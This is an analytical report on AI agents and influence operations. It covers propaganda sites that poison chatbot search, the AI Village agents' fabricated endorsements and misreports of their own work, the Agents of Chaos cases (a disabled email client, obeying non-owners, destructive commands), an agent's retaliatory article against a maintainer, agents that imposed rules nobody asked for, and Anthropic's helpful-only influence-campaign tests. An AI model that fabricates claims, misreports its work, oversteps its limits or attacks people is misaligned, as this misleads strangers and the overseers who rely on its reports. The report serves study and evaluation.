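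The two tests used different questions, so the gap between 95% and 64% does not measure how often Sonnet 4.6 searched and then failed. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where the rules had recently changed or might soon change, which probably made the questions harder than average. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the errors came after the decision to search. The share of accurate and complete answers also fell from 71% for questions in English to 55% for questions in Spanish.

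Error rates also depend heavily on the questions and the grading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with none in States United's second round. Forum AI's headline failure rate of 90% also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

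### BrowseComp and current news

The best-known test of difficult searches is OpenAI's BrowseComp. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* describes it as 1,266 questions that require persistent, creative searching but have short, easily checked answers. The highest score in Steel.dev's compilation of results is 93.3%, by a team of Claude Mythos 5 agents. Among single agents, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, the open-weight model Kimi K3 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 90.8%. AREX-2, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0% in September, about the same as GPT-5.5 in April. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

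A high score shows that an agent can find a well-hidden fact, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on political news. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* notes that the answers do not change over time, so an old page is as good as a new one. Each question also has an answer that evidence on the web supports. In contrast, someone may ask whether an army has captured a village when it has not, and the agent should then reply that no reliable source reports it. Claude Opus 5 could also use up to 10 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, far more than a chatbot would normally use on a question.

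BrowseComp rewards agents for searching until they find the rare page that has the answer. This skill can be a drawback when a story is invented, because the only pages that have it may belong to the people who invented it or to others who copied them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

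A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, they cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that a propagandist had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators built the network for that purpose.

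A chatbot may repeat claims from planted articles because the articles were in its training data or because it found them in a live search. NewsGuard's 33% figure does not separate these two cases.

### Why a second study found lower rates

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, reports much lower figures. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the false claim.

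The two studies used different questions. NewsGuard based its questions only on stories from the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 questions. They took five from NewsGuard and wrote five more about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three concerned familiar claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

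The prompts were also worded differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether something had happened and requested a yes or no, with an explanation and sources. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts tried to provoke falsehoods or presented them as facts, according to an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* A chatbot that is asked why an invented event happened has to notice and reject the premise, which is harder than answering no. The piece also says that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they warned that a claim was unverified. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each difference contributed.

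Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mainly unreliable pages. Their results fit this explanation. None of the 96 answers to the three familiar questions cited Pravda, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers about details found only in Pravda stories.

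The explanation fits the false answers less well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers may have come from other sources, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model made them up. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, and ChatGPT gave none. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the difference probably came more from how Copilot searched than from the underlying model.

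A data void does not rule out manipulation either. A person who invents an event creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered, and Lawfare describes how false stories exploit such gaps once fringe sites have repeated them widely. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a network targeting gaps would be more selective. This is a fair argument about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them, and a chatbot that finds one of those articles is still misled.

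### Repeats in 2026

The largest later study supports the lower estimates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. The answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they came from ordinary news. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

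Other 2026 studies found higher rates by asking about narrower subjects. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promoted them and mainstream media had barely covered them. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers. That figure, like NewsGuard's, includes answers that came with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in roughly a fifth of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral in roughly a third (48%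 of those that repeated it). Claude's problem was not an inability to find information, since it scores 84.7% on BrowseComp. It read more sources than Mistral, including more Russian state-aligned ones, but it also warned about or contradicted the claims more often.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says this had not happened, although Russian state media had reported it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

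Blocking known propaganda sites did not solve the problem. In a test of 34 matched answers from Claude, blocking a list of 191 sites reduced the number of cases in which those sites appeared in the search results from 30 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Other sites had probably repeated the same claims.

The studies support a fairly narrow worry about minor events that reliable outlets have ignored. Chatbots are much easier to mislead about these than about well-known falsehoods, which they usually handle well. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, no model endorsed misleading claims about US elections in more than 4% of its English answers.

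### Effects on campaigns and on other people's agents

Poor search weakens a campaign's own research. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke claims that general models such as Claude and ChatGPT will not, on their own, reliably find, collect and analyse good sources. Yayboke gives no test results and is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a data company. Judging by BrowseComp scores, the claim now looks too broad for finding obscure facts. It is more plausible for the information a campaign needs, such as what a particular audience is discussing this week. That information changes quickly and is often local or in a language other than English, and models answered similar questions poorly in the election tests. An agent with outdated information may write about a dispute that has ended or a candidate who has withdrawn, and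 may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

When agents accept search results uncritically, a campaign can use other people's agents to spread its claims. An honest user's agent may put a false claim from a planted page into a briefing, summary or post, where readers see the user's name instead of the original source. The campaign only has to publish pages that agents will find, and it needs no personas, social media accounts or working agents of its own. A planted page can also carry a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads, but a false claim can spread without one.

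No one knows how often this happens outside tests. Alyukov and colleagues think it is rare, because a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must also fail. They want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help settle the question. Most of these studies examined answers that a person would read directly, with any warnings attached. An agent that turns search results into a finished post may drop those warnings. For example, Claude's note that only Russian state media had reported the capture of Volnoye would help readers only if the published post included it.

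## Agents given live email, blogs and social accounts

When an agent has a real inbox or blog, a badly chosen action can reach a stranger, whereas in a benchmark it lowers a score. An agent with live accounts may fail to carry out an action, report success when the action failed, or succeed at something it should not have done. Tests of tool use mostly measure the first problem and sometimes the second, but the incidents that upset people outside the experiments mostly involved actions that succeeded.

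### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a US non-profit. It began in April 2025 with four agents and had 27 by August 2026, each based on a different model. Every agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. Staff usually set a new goal each week and rarely step in otherwise. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents keep written notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After about 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then starts afresh from its notes.

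In October 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that helps people check which benefits they qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Later, when the goal was to create a popular puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses. A timeline on Sage's website, AI Digest, mentions more than 50 charities and more than 120 emails about the game, but a language model wrote its summaries, which carry a warning about accuracy.

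Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its staff replied to different agents, and both declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents' claims then became more exaggerated. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded, though the agent o3 had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 correctly understood the rejection it received, but later wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Most agents' emails about the game were accurate at first, but after five or ten messages they began to include invented testimonials and usage figures, and teachers who supposedly used the game every day.

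The agents' notes and group chat help explain how this happened. Opus 4.1 never reconciled the rejection with Sonnet 4.5's claim of support, though its notes contained both. Agents in a group learn about the world from each other's messages as well as from their tools, and those messages may be wrong. In another episode, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours.

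Tekofsky found no sign in the Claude agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive the charities. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a wider review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. That is about one case for every 1,700 summaries, although a summary can omit an intention. A charity that read one of the emails and concluded that a well-known organisation backed the tool would have been misled whether or not the agents intended it. Influence operations also exaggerate their support, but here agents did so without anyone planning a campaign.

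Some agents also misreported their own work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 announced that it had sent outreach emails for its online store and set up pages on Instagram and Google. A viewer wrote in to say that none of this had happened. When o3 could not find a piece of information, it often made up a plausible placeholder, saved it in its notes and later treated it as real. The agents made these errors without any misleading success message from a tool, so a better tool would not have prevented them.

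### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the Village's public data in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and used Gmail's ordinary web page to email him. Its session ended three times before it finished, and each time it noted what it had done and what remained so it could resume where it left off. After clicking "Send", it checked that the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The agents called this check "Law M". According to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, they invented it because agents sometimes believed they had sent emails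 that never went out.

The agent used its tools well. It found a real address, recovered from interruptions, sent the email once and confirmed that it had gone out. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, got similar emails within the same half hour.

Willison argues that agents can be expected to make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them write to strangers without human review. The earlier emails support this argument, since most of their false claims failed to reach anyone only by luck, because the addresses were invented. That protection is lost when an agent finds real addresses and checks its sent folder. However, the two episodes involved different models and goals, and the email to Pike contained no such false claims.

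Sage changed its rules only after Pike's complaint. Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison's readers that staff had instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and conceded that they probably should have done so during the poverty goal. Staff had already intervened once that year, when agents recruiting people for an experiment risked misleading them about payment and ethics approval. By mid-2026, a person also had to approve the recipient and text of any outreach, and did so only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says the agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it. Agents may still write to AIs outside the Village and reply to people who contact them. The rule depends partly on the agents' obedience because, as Willison points out, an agent with a browser could open a free email account elsewhere.

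Agents that can publish easily may still fail to find an audience. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares two charity fundraisers. The first raised about $2,000 in 2025, and the second raised $510 with much more capable models. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to weaker interest from human viewers, who had been the main donors and could no longer join the agents' chat. The agents also promoted the second fundraiser mostly to other AIs, possibly in part because of limits on contacting people. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 struggled to get ten followers on Twitter, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds in 2025. The most popular of the blogs the agents wrote that year, by Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. The agents' readers and customers were often people who already followed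 the experiment.

Newer models can also err by being too cautious. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that the GPT-5.6 agents limited their own outreach more strictly than their instructions required. One of them, Luna, filled its notes with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was to contact other agents.

### Researchers trying to make agents fail

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, and access to the chat service Discord, files and a command line for controlling a computer. Some interactions were harmless and others were attempts to exploit the agents. The paper presents eleven cases, along with some attacks that failed. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and selected the cases, so the study shows what can go wrong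 but not how often.

In one case, an agent in a dispute over keeping information confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client. It did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone, so it may have failed to protect the secret.

In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. In the AI Village, anyone could look for Sonnet 3.7's Instagram page and see that it didn't exist, but the owner of a private agent would have to inspect the files or the mailbox to check.

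In other failures, the action worked as the agent intended. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some picked up unsafe practices from other agents. The *Agents of Chaos* website also lists libellous claims that agents shared among themselves. The false story about Heifer had spread similarly, from one agent's message to the next.

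These failures also make it harder to tell who is responsible for what an agent publishes. If strangers can direct an agent, a given post may come from their instructions rather than its owner's.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. By the agent's own measurements, the change cut the time for one operation by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors.

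According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and found that Shambaugh had made similar speed improvements, including one of 25%. It wrote an article of about 1,100 words that used this to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy and blamed the rejection on ego and insecurity. It published the article on its own website and posted a link under the closed request.

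The agent made several execution errors. When the system couldn't find the command for working with GitHub, the site that hosts the code, the agent gave the command's full location. Its first comment contained a wrong link, which it deleted and replaced. It also saved the article in two folders after failing to identify which one its website used. These errors didn't stop it from publishing the article, and it accurately reported that it had done so. The lasting problem was that the agent had attacked a named person. It afterwards listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons, and later published an apology.

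Shambaugh called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A gatekeeper here is someone who decides which code enters software that many other programs depend on. The term "influence operation" fits only in part. The article tried to change a maintainer's decision through public pressure, and nobody knew who was running the agent. But the episode looks more like a single act of retaliation, because the agent presented itself as an AI, used one identity and invented no supporters, and there was no sign of a coordinated effort.

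The attack could damage Shambaugh's reputation even without a wider campaign behind it. Shambaugh says the article contained obvious factual errors, and anyone searching for Shambaugh's name could find it. Within days the established technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never given. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that an AI tool had made them up and that the site retracted the story. The reporter's tool had no connection with Rathbun.

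It is hard to say how much damage the AI agent's post about Shambaugh did. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that a quick public rebuttal had worked so far. Shambaugh had recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how such agents worked and had time to respond the same day. Someone without those advantages might have suffered more.

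### How far the agent acted alone

The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the article appeared, in a statement quoted in a later post on The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a widely available harness, and its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own work, respond to issues on GitHub and write frequently on a blog where the operator could follow its progress. When the agent mentioned comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

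The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. In the statement, the operator claims to have "did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator as apologizing to Shambaugh if the "experiment" had done any personal harm.

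The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also included instructions not to behave badly towards people or leak private information. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh notes that it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. It is unclear who wrote all of it. OpenClaw's default file allows the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and may have changed its file under that influence.

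Shambaugh considers three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a long break, did its research faster than a person could, and already had a blog |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward |
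| A person wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and many supposed agents on Moltbook were people |

The 59 hours of activity, with the article published eight hours in, are good evidence against the third explanation but much weaker evidence against the second. An operator could have sent one short order without leaving a trace on GitHub, and the public has no logs of the agent's private messages. *Agents of Chaos* suggests that an outsider could also have given the agent the idea, though no evidence points to that here.

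Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, written before the operator's statement, was more sceptical and judged a mix of generated text and human intervention likely. Pixel Envy also says the agent took the article down after apologising, but Shambaugh says it stayed up. The operator's statement fits Shambaugh's main explanation, but the operator had an obvious reason to play down any part in the attack.

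If the statement is true, "autonomous" fairly describes the agent's decision to attack and its research, writing and publication. "Unsupervised" is a better word for the whole arrangement, because the operator chose the agent's line of work, gave it a place to publish, told it to answer critics without asking and did not review what it wrote. The word also fits the AI Village emails, which Sage's staff examined only after the agents had tried to send them. In both cases, people gave agents the means to contact strangers and let the agents decide when to use them.

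Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the person attacked, since an operator who wanted such an article could ask for one. But it does affect how much labour an operation would need. The operator describes routinely replying in five to ten words, which would leave one person time to run many agents. Switching between models from several companies also meant that no single developer could see everything the agent did.

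## Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic uses a simulation to test how well an agent would carry out an influence campaign that someone had planned, because nobody can responsibly test this on the public. The simulation has invented platforms and uses Anthropic's own models as the audience. The AI Village and MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh don't show this, because the Village's agents were not trying to run an influence operation and the article was a single attack.

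Scores on this test rose quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic judged that its strongest model still needed a person to direct most of the work. In September, a newer model scored so close to the maximum that Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the more serious of the company's two thresholds for manipulation.

### How the test works

The model runs in a harness connected to several simulated social media platforms. Anthropic gives it tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track metrics, then tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. To keep the campaign going, the model has to adapt to obstacles like those on real platforms, such as account bans and limits on how often an account can act. Any current model can write the posts, so most of the difficulty probably lies in handling these obstacles and running many accounts at once.

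Anthropic has used the same two scenarios in every version of the test. In the voter-suppression scenario, the model has to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through astroturfing, making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. In the domestic polarization scenario, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages adapted to each group's culture.

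Anthropic scores each run against a list of criteria and publishes the results in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The cards don't include the criteria, perhaps because people running real influence campaigns could use them, so outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from good planning and writing and how much from actions that worked.

### Why Anthropic tests a helpful-only version

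In April, Anthropic gave the two scenarios to fully trained models, the kind it releases. They generally refused from the start, so they met almost none of the criteria. The fully trained versions of later models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also refused. All the published scores therefore come from helpful-only versions, and they show what an operator could do with a model that did not refuse.

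The refusals are evidence about an easy case, because both scenarios state their purpose openly and Anthropic calls them clear violations of its usage policy. A real operator could hide the purpose or divide the work into requests that look harmless. Models are somewhat less dependable when the purpose emerges gradually. In simulated conversations that used the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

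Bechard and colleagues found that results also depend on the harness, so a helpful-only score is not an upper limit on ability. An operator with better software than Anthropic's test harness might get more out of the model, and one with worse software would get less.

### The first results

The first published results are in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Each scenario had 70 criteria, and a model's score is the average share of criteria it met.

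| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 29 for polarization. It led Opus 4.6 by about four criteria in one scenario and six in the other. The card gives no margin of error for these scores. Anthropic later said it had run each scenario only three times in earlier releases, so luck could explain part of such small gaps.

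Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview needed "substantial human direction" for most operational steps. It could not manage personas and networks of accounts effectively on its own, coordinate the delivery of content, or carry out social engineering (deceiving people to gain their trust or cooperation) on a large scale. Independent evaluators, whom Anthropic does not name, got similar results. Anthropic did not list writing among the weaknesses, most of which involve the parts of an operation that depend on accounts and working tools.

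Later that month, Anthropic described the results less precisely in an election safeguards update for the general public, writing that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks without safeguards. In the system card, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored above half in the voter-suppression scenario but not in the polarization scenario. The statement is correct if it refers to the average of the two scenarios, which is 50.8% for Mythos Preview and about 44% for Opus 4.6. Readers could also easily misread it as meaning that the model finished half of its campaigns, but a model can meet half the criteria in every run without ever completing a campaign that would work.

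### The July 2026 redesign

Anthropic rebuilt the test for the release of Claude Opus 5 in July because, it said, both platform defences and influence operators' methods had become more sophisticated. The model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address before it could create an account. This makes the simulation more like a real operation, where failing at this step prevents all the later ones.

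The model could also now read replies to its own posts. Without them, a model can publish on a schedule, but it can't hold a conversation or learn from what people say. In some runs, the simulated operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through, so a model that kept following its original plan would be working towards the wrong goal.

The new version varied the size of the operation, whereas earlier versions had varied how strongly the platforms resisted. Its three levels differed in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level but published only the median score at the highest level, out of 32 points. It also rewrote the scoring rules to make them more objective and consistent.

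Scores from before July can't be compared with later ones. Mythos Preview's 59.5% for voter suppression is an average share of 70 criteria in an easier environment, while Opus 5's 23.5 points (73% of the maximum) is a median under new scoring rules at the largest size. The relative difficulty of the scenarios also changed. All three models in the April card did better at voter suppression than at polarization, while three of the four models tested in July did better at polarization.

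The scores from July and September do belong together, because Anthropic used the same method for both.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarization (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on voter suppression and 5 points higher on polarization. By contrast, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are too close to rank. Each leads in one scenario, and their voter suppression scores differ by only half a point, which is how much the median moves if one of the two middle runs scores one point higher.

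Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Anthropic describes the model's helpful-only version as more capable on this test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In November, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it moderately more capable than the model before it. Mythos 5.1's scores are therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's most capable model can do.

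### The two thresholds for manipulation

Anthropic judges the results against its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic summarises the framework's two tiers of harmful manipulation in the system card for Mythos 5.1.

A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, choosing its targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight, and can also manipulate individuals. Anthropic's examples of manipulation are building relationships on its own, exploiting trust, and changing someone's beliefs over a long period without them noticing.

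The percentages depend on what one counts. Suppose an agent publishes 2,000 posts, and a person makes the campaign's 20 strategic decisions. The person accounts for about 1% of the actions but all of the strategy. This campaign is well within the 10% limit if the limit refers to actions, but far outside it if it refers to decisions. The system card doesn't settle which is meant. Tier 1 has the same problem. Mythos Preview's 59.5% doesn't prove that it had automated over half of the infrastructure steps, because the test's criteria are not a list of those steps.

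The definition of Tier 2 also combines operational and interpersonal abilities, which need not go together. An agent might keep hundreds of accounts running without help but post nothing but slogans. Another might be very good at winning one person's trust in a private conversation but unable to recover when a platform bans its accounts. The simulated campaign is much better suited to detecting operational ability.

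### From "substantial human direction" to "inconclusive"

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. In July, it wrote that Opus 5 would need such direction for many steps of a real campaign, and that the model remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation.

On September 1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range it associates with Tier 2. It said the helpful-only version had "operational capability in running influence campaigns" but classified Tier 2 as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer separated models near the threshold. The audience was also simulated, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep a belief it had given them.

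These are fair limits on the evidence, but the scores don't clearly explain why Anthropic's verdict changed. Opus 5 earned 81% of the points in the polarization scenario and was judged "well below" an autonomous operation, while Mythos 5.1 earned 89% and was placed in the Tier 2 range. The last few points may be much harder to earn than the rest, or Anthropic may have considered more than the score. The larger gap in the voter-suppression scenario, from 73% to 92%, probably mattered too. Readers can't check these explanations because Anthropic doesn't state where the Tier 2 range begins.

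Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic's other risk categories, which is that the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise with each model, and then decides whether a threshold has been crossed without having made clear which number would count. Mowshowitz was writing about dangers such as biological weapons, and thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. For the influence test, Anthropic at least disclosed that the score fell in the range that was supposed to indicate Tier 2, though it had little commercial reason to do so. Publishing a cut-off beforehand would make such a result harder to set aside.

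Anthropic has handled uncertainty about chemical and biological weapons differently. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these kinds, so it treats such models as though they can and applies the corresponding protections. With manipulation, it left the question open while it improves its safeguards and builds a new test. Tolerating more doubt is defensible where the possible harm is less catastrophic. Still, "inconclusive" here means that Mythos 5.1 may have reached Tier 2.

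### What a median leaves out

Someone who wants to run a campaign with little supervision needs to know how often it would go badly wrong. The published scores don't show this because they are medians, which depend only on the middle of the results.

With eight runs, the median is the average of the fourth- and fifth-highest scores. For Mythos 5.1 in the voter-suppression scenario, these two scores must add up to 59. Neither can exceed 32, so at least five of the eight runs scored 27 or more, which is very good. The other three could have scored as low as zero. By the same reasoning, at least five runs in the polarization scenario scored 25 or more.

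Two invented models show how much this could matter:

| | Scores in eight runs | Median | Average | Runs scoring 27 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 29, 29, 29, 29, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 29, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 29.5 | 18.6 | 5 of 8 |

If a score of 27 counts as success, model A's estimated pass^3 is 1 and model B's is C(5, 3) / C(8, 3) = 10/56, or about 0.18. An operator who left three campaigns to model B would expect all three to succeed less than one time in five.

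Mythos 5.1 may well have been as steady as model A, but its card doesn't include the scores needed to check. Publishing all eight, or just the lowest, would be enough. Collapsed runs would at least have lowered the average that Anthropic reported in April, although three runs were too few to reveal a failure that happens one time in eight.

If a failed campaign only wastes computing time, model B's estimated pass@3 of 0.98 matters more to the operator. But one bad run may end the operation if it exposes the accounts or the person behind them.

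A single run's score also combines many actions into one number. If a campaign needed 500 tool calls, each with an independent 99% chance of success, all of them would succeed in about 0.7% of runs. A model that scores 29.5 on a large campaign must therefore make errors very rarely, recover from most of them, or lose few points when it doesn't recover. Rare errors or frequent recovery would be evidence of reliability, but a small penalty for unrecovered errors would be a weakness in the scoring, since a strong persona could make up for posts that never appeared. Scores for each stage would help show which explanation is correct.

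The scores at the two smaller sizes would also be useful, but Anthropic doesn't give them in the cards. If a model did almost as well with a large operation as with a small one, that would suggest that its errors don't accumulate as it takes on more accounts. A steep drop would suggest that an operator should keep the campaigns small or supervise them closely.

### Scores near the maximum

Mythos 5.1 had 2.5 points left to gain in the voter-suppression scenario and 3.5 in the polarization scenario. A later model could score at most that much higher, even if it could run a campaign ten times as large. If two models both score around 30, the test can't show which is more capable, and their order may depend on chance or small quirks of the scoring. For the same reason, Opus 5.5 being "slightly less capable" than Mythos 5.1 near the top of this scale could reflect a small or large difference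 in ability.

A test with this problem is said to be saturated. Saturation makes the scores less useful for ranking models, but it does not weaken the evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test. Saturation is therefore the less reassuring of Anthropic's two reasons for calling the result inconclusive. The test was too easy to show where Tier 2 begins, so a model well past the threshold would have got much the same score as one just short of it.

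Anthropic introduced the redesigned test on July 24, and by September 1, less than six weeks later, a model scored close to the maximum at the highest level of difficulty. Anthropic is now developing another version that should reflect real conditions better. If that version uses a new scale, its scores will again not be comparable with the old ones. Anyone measuring progress would then have only a few short series of results, each covering a handful of models.

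### Simulated audiences and simulated platforms

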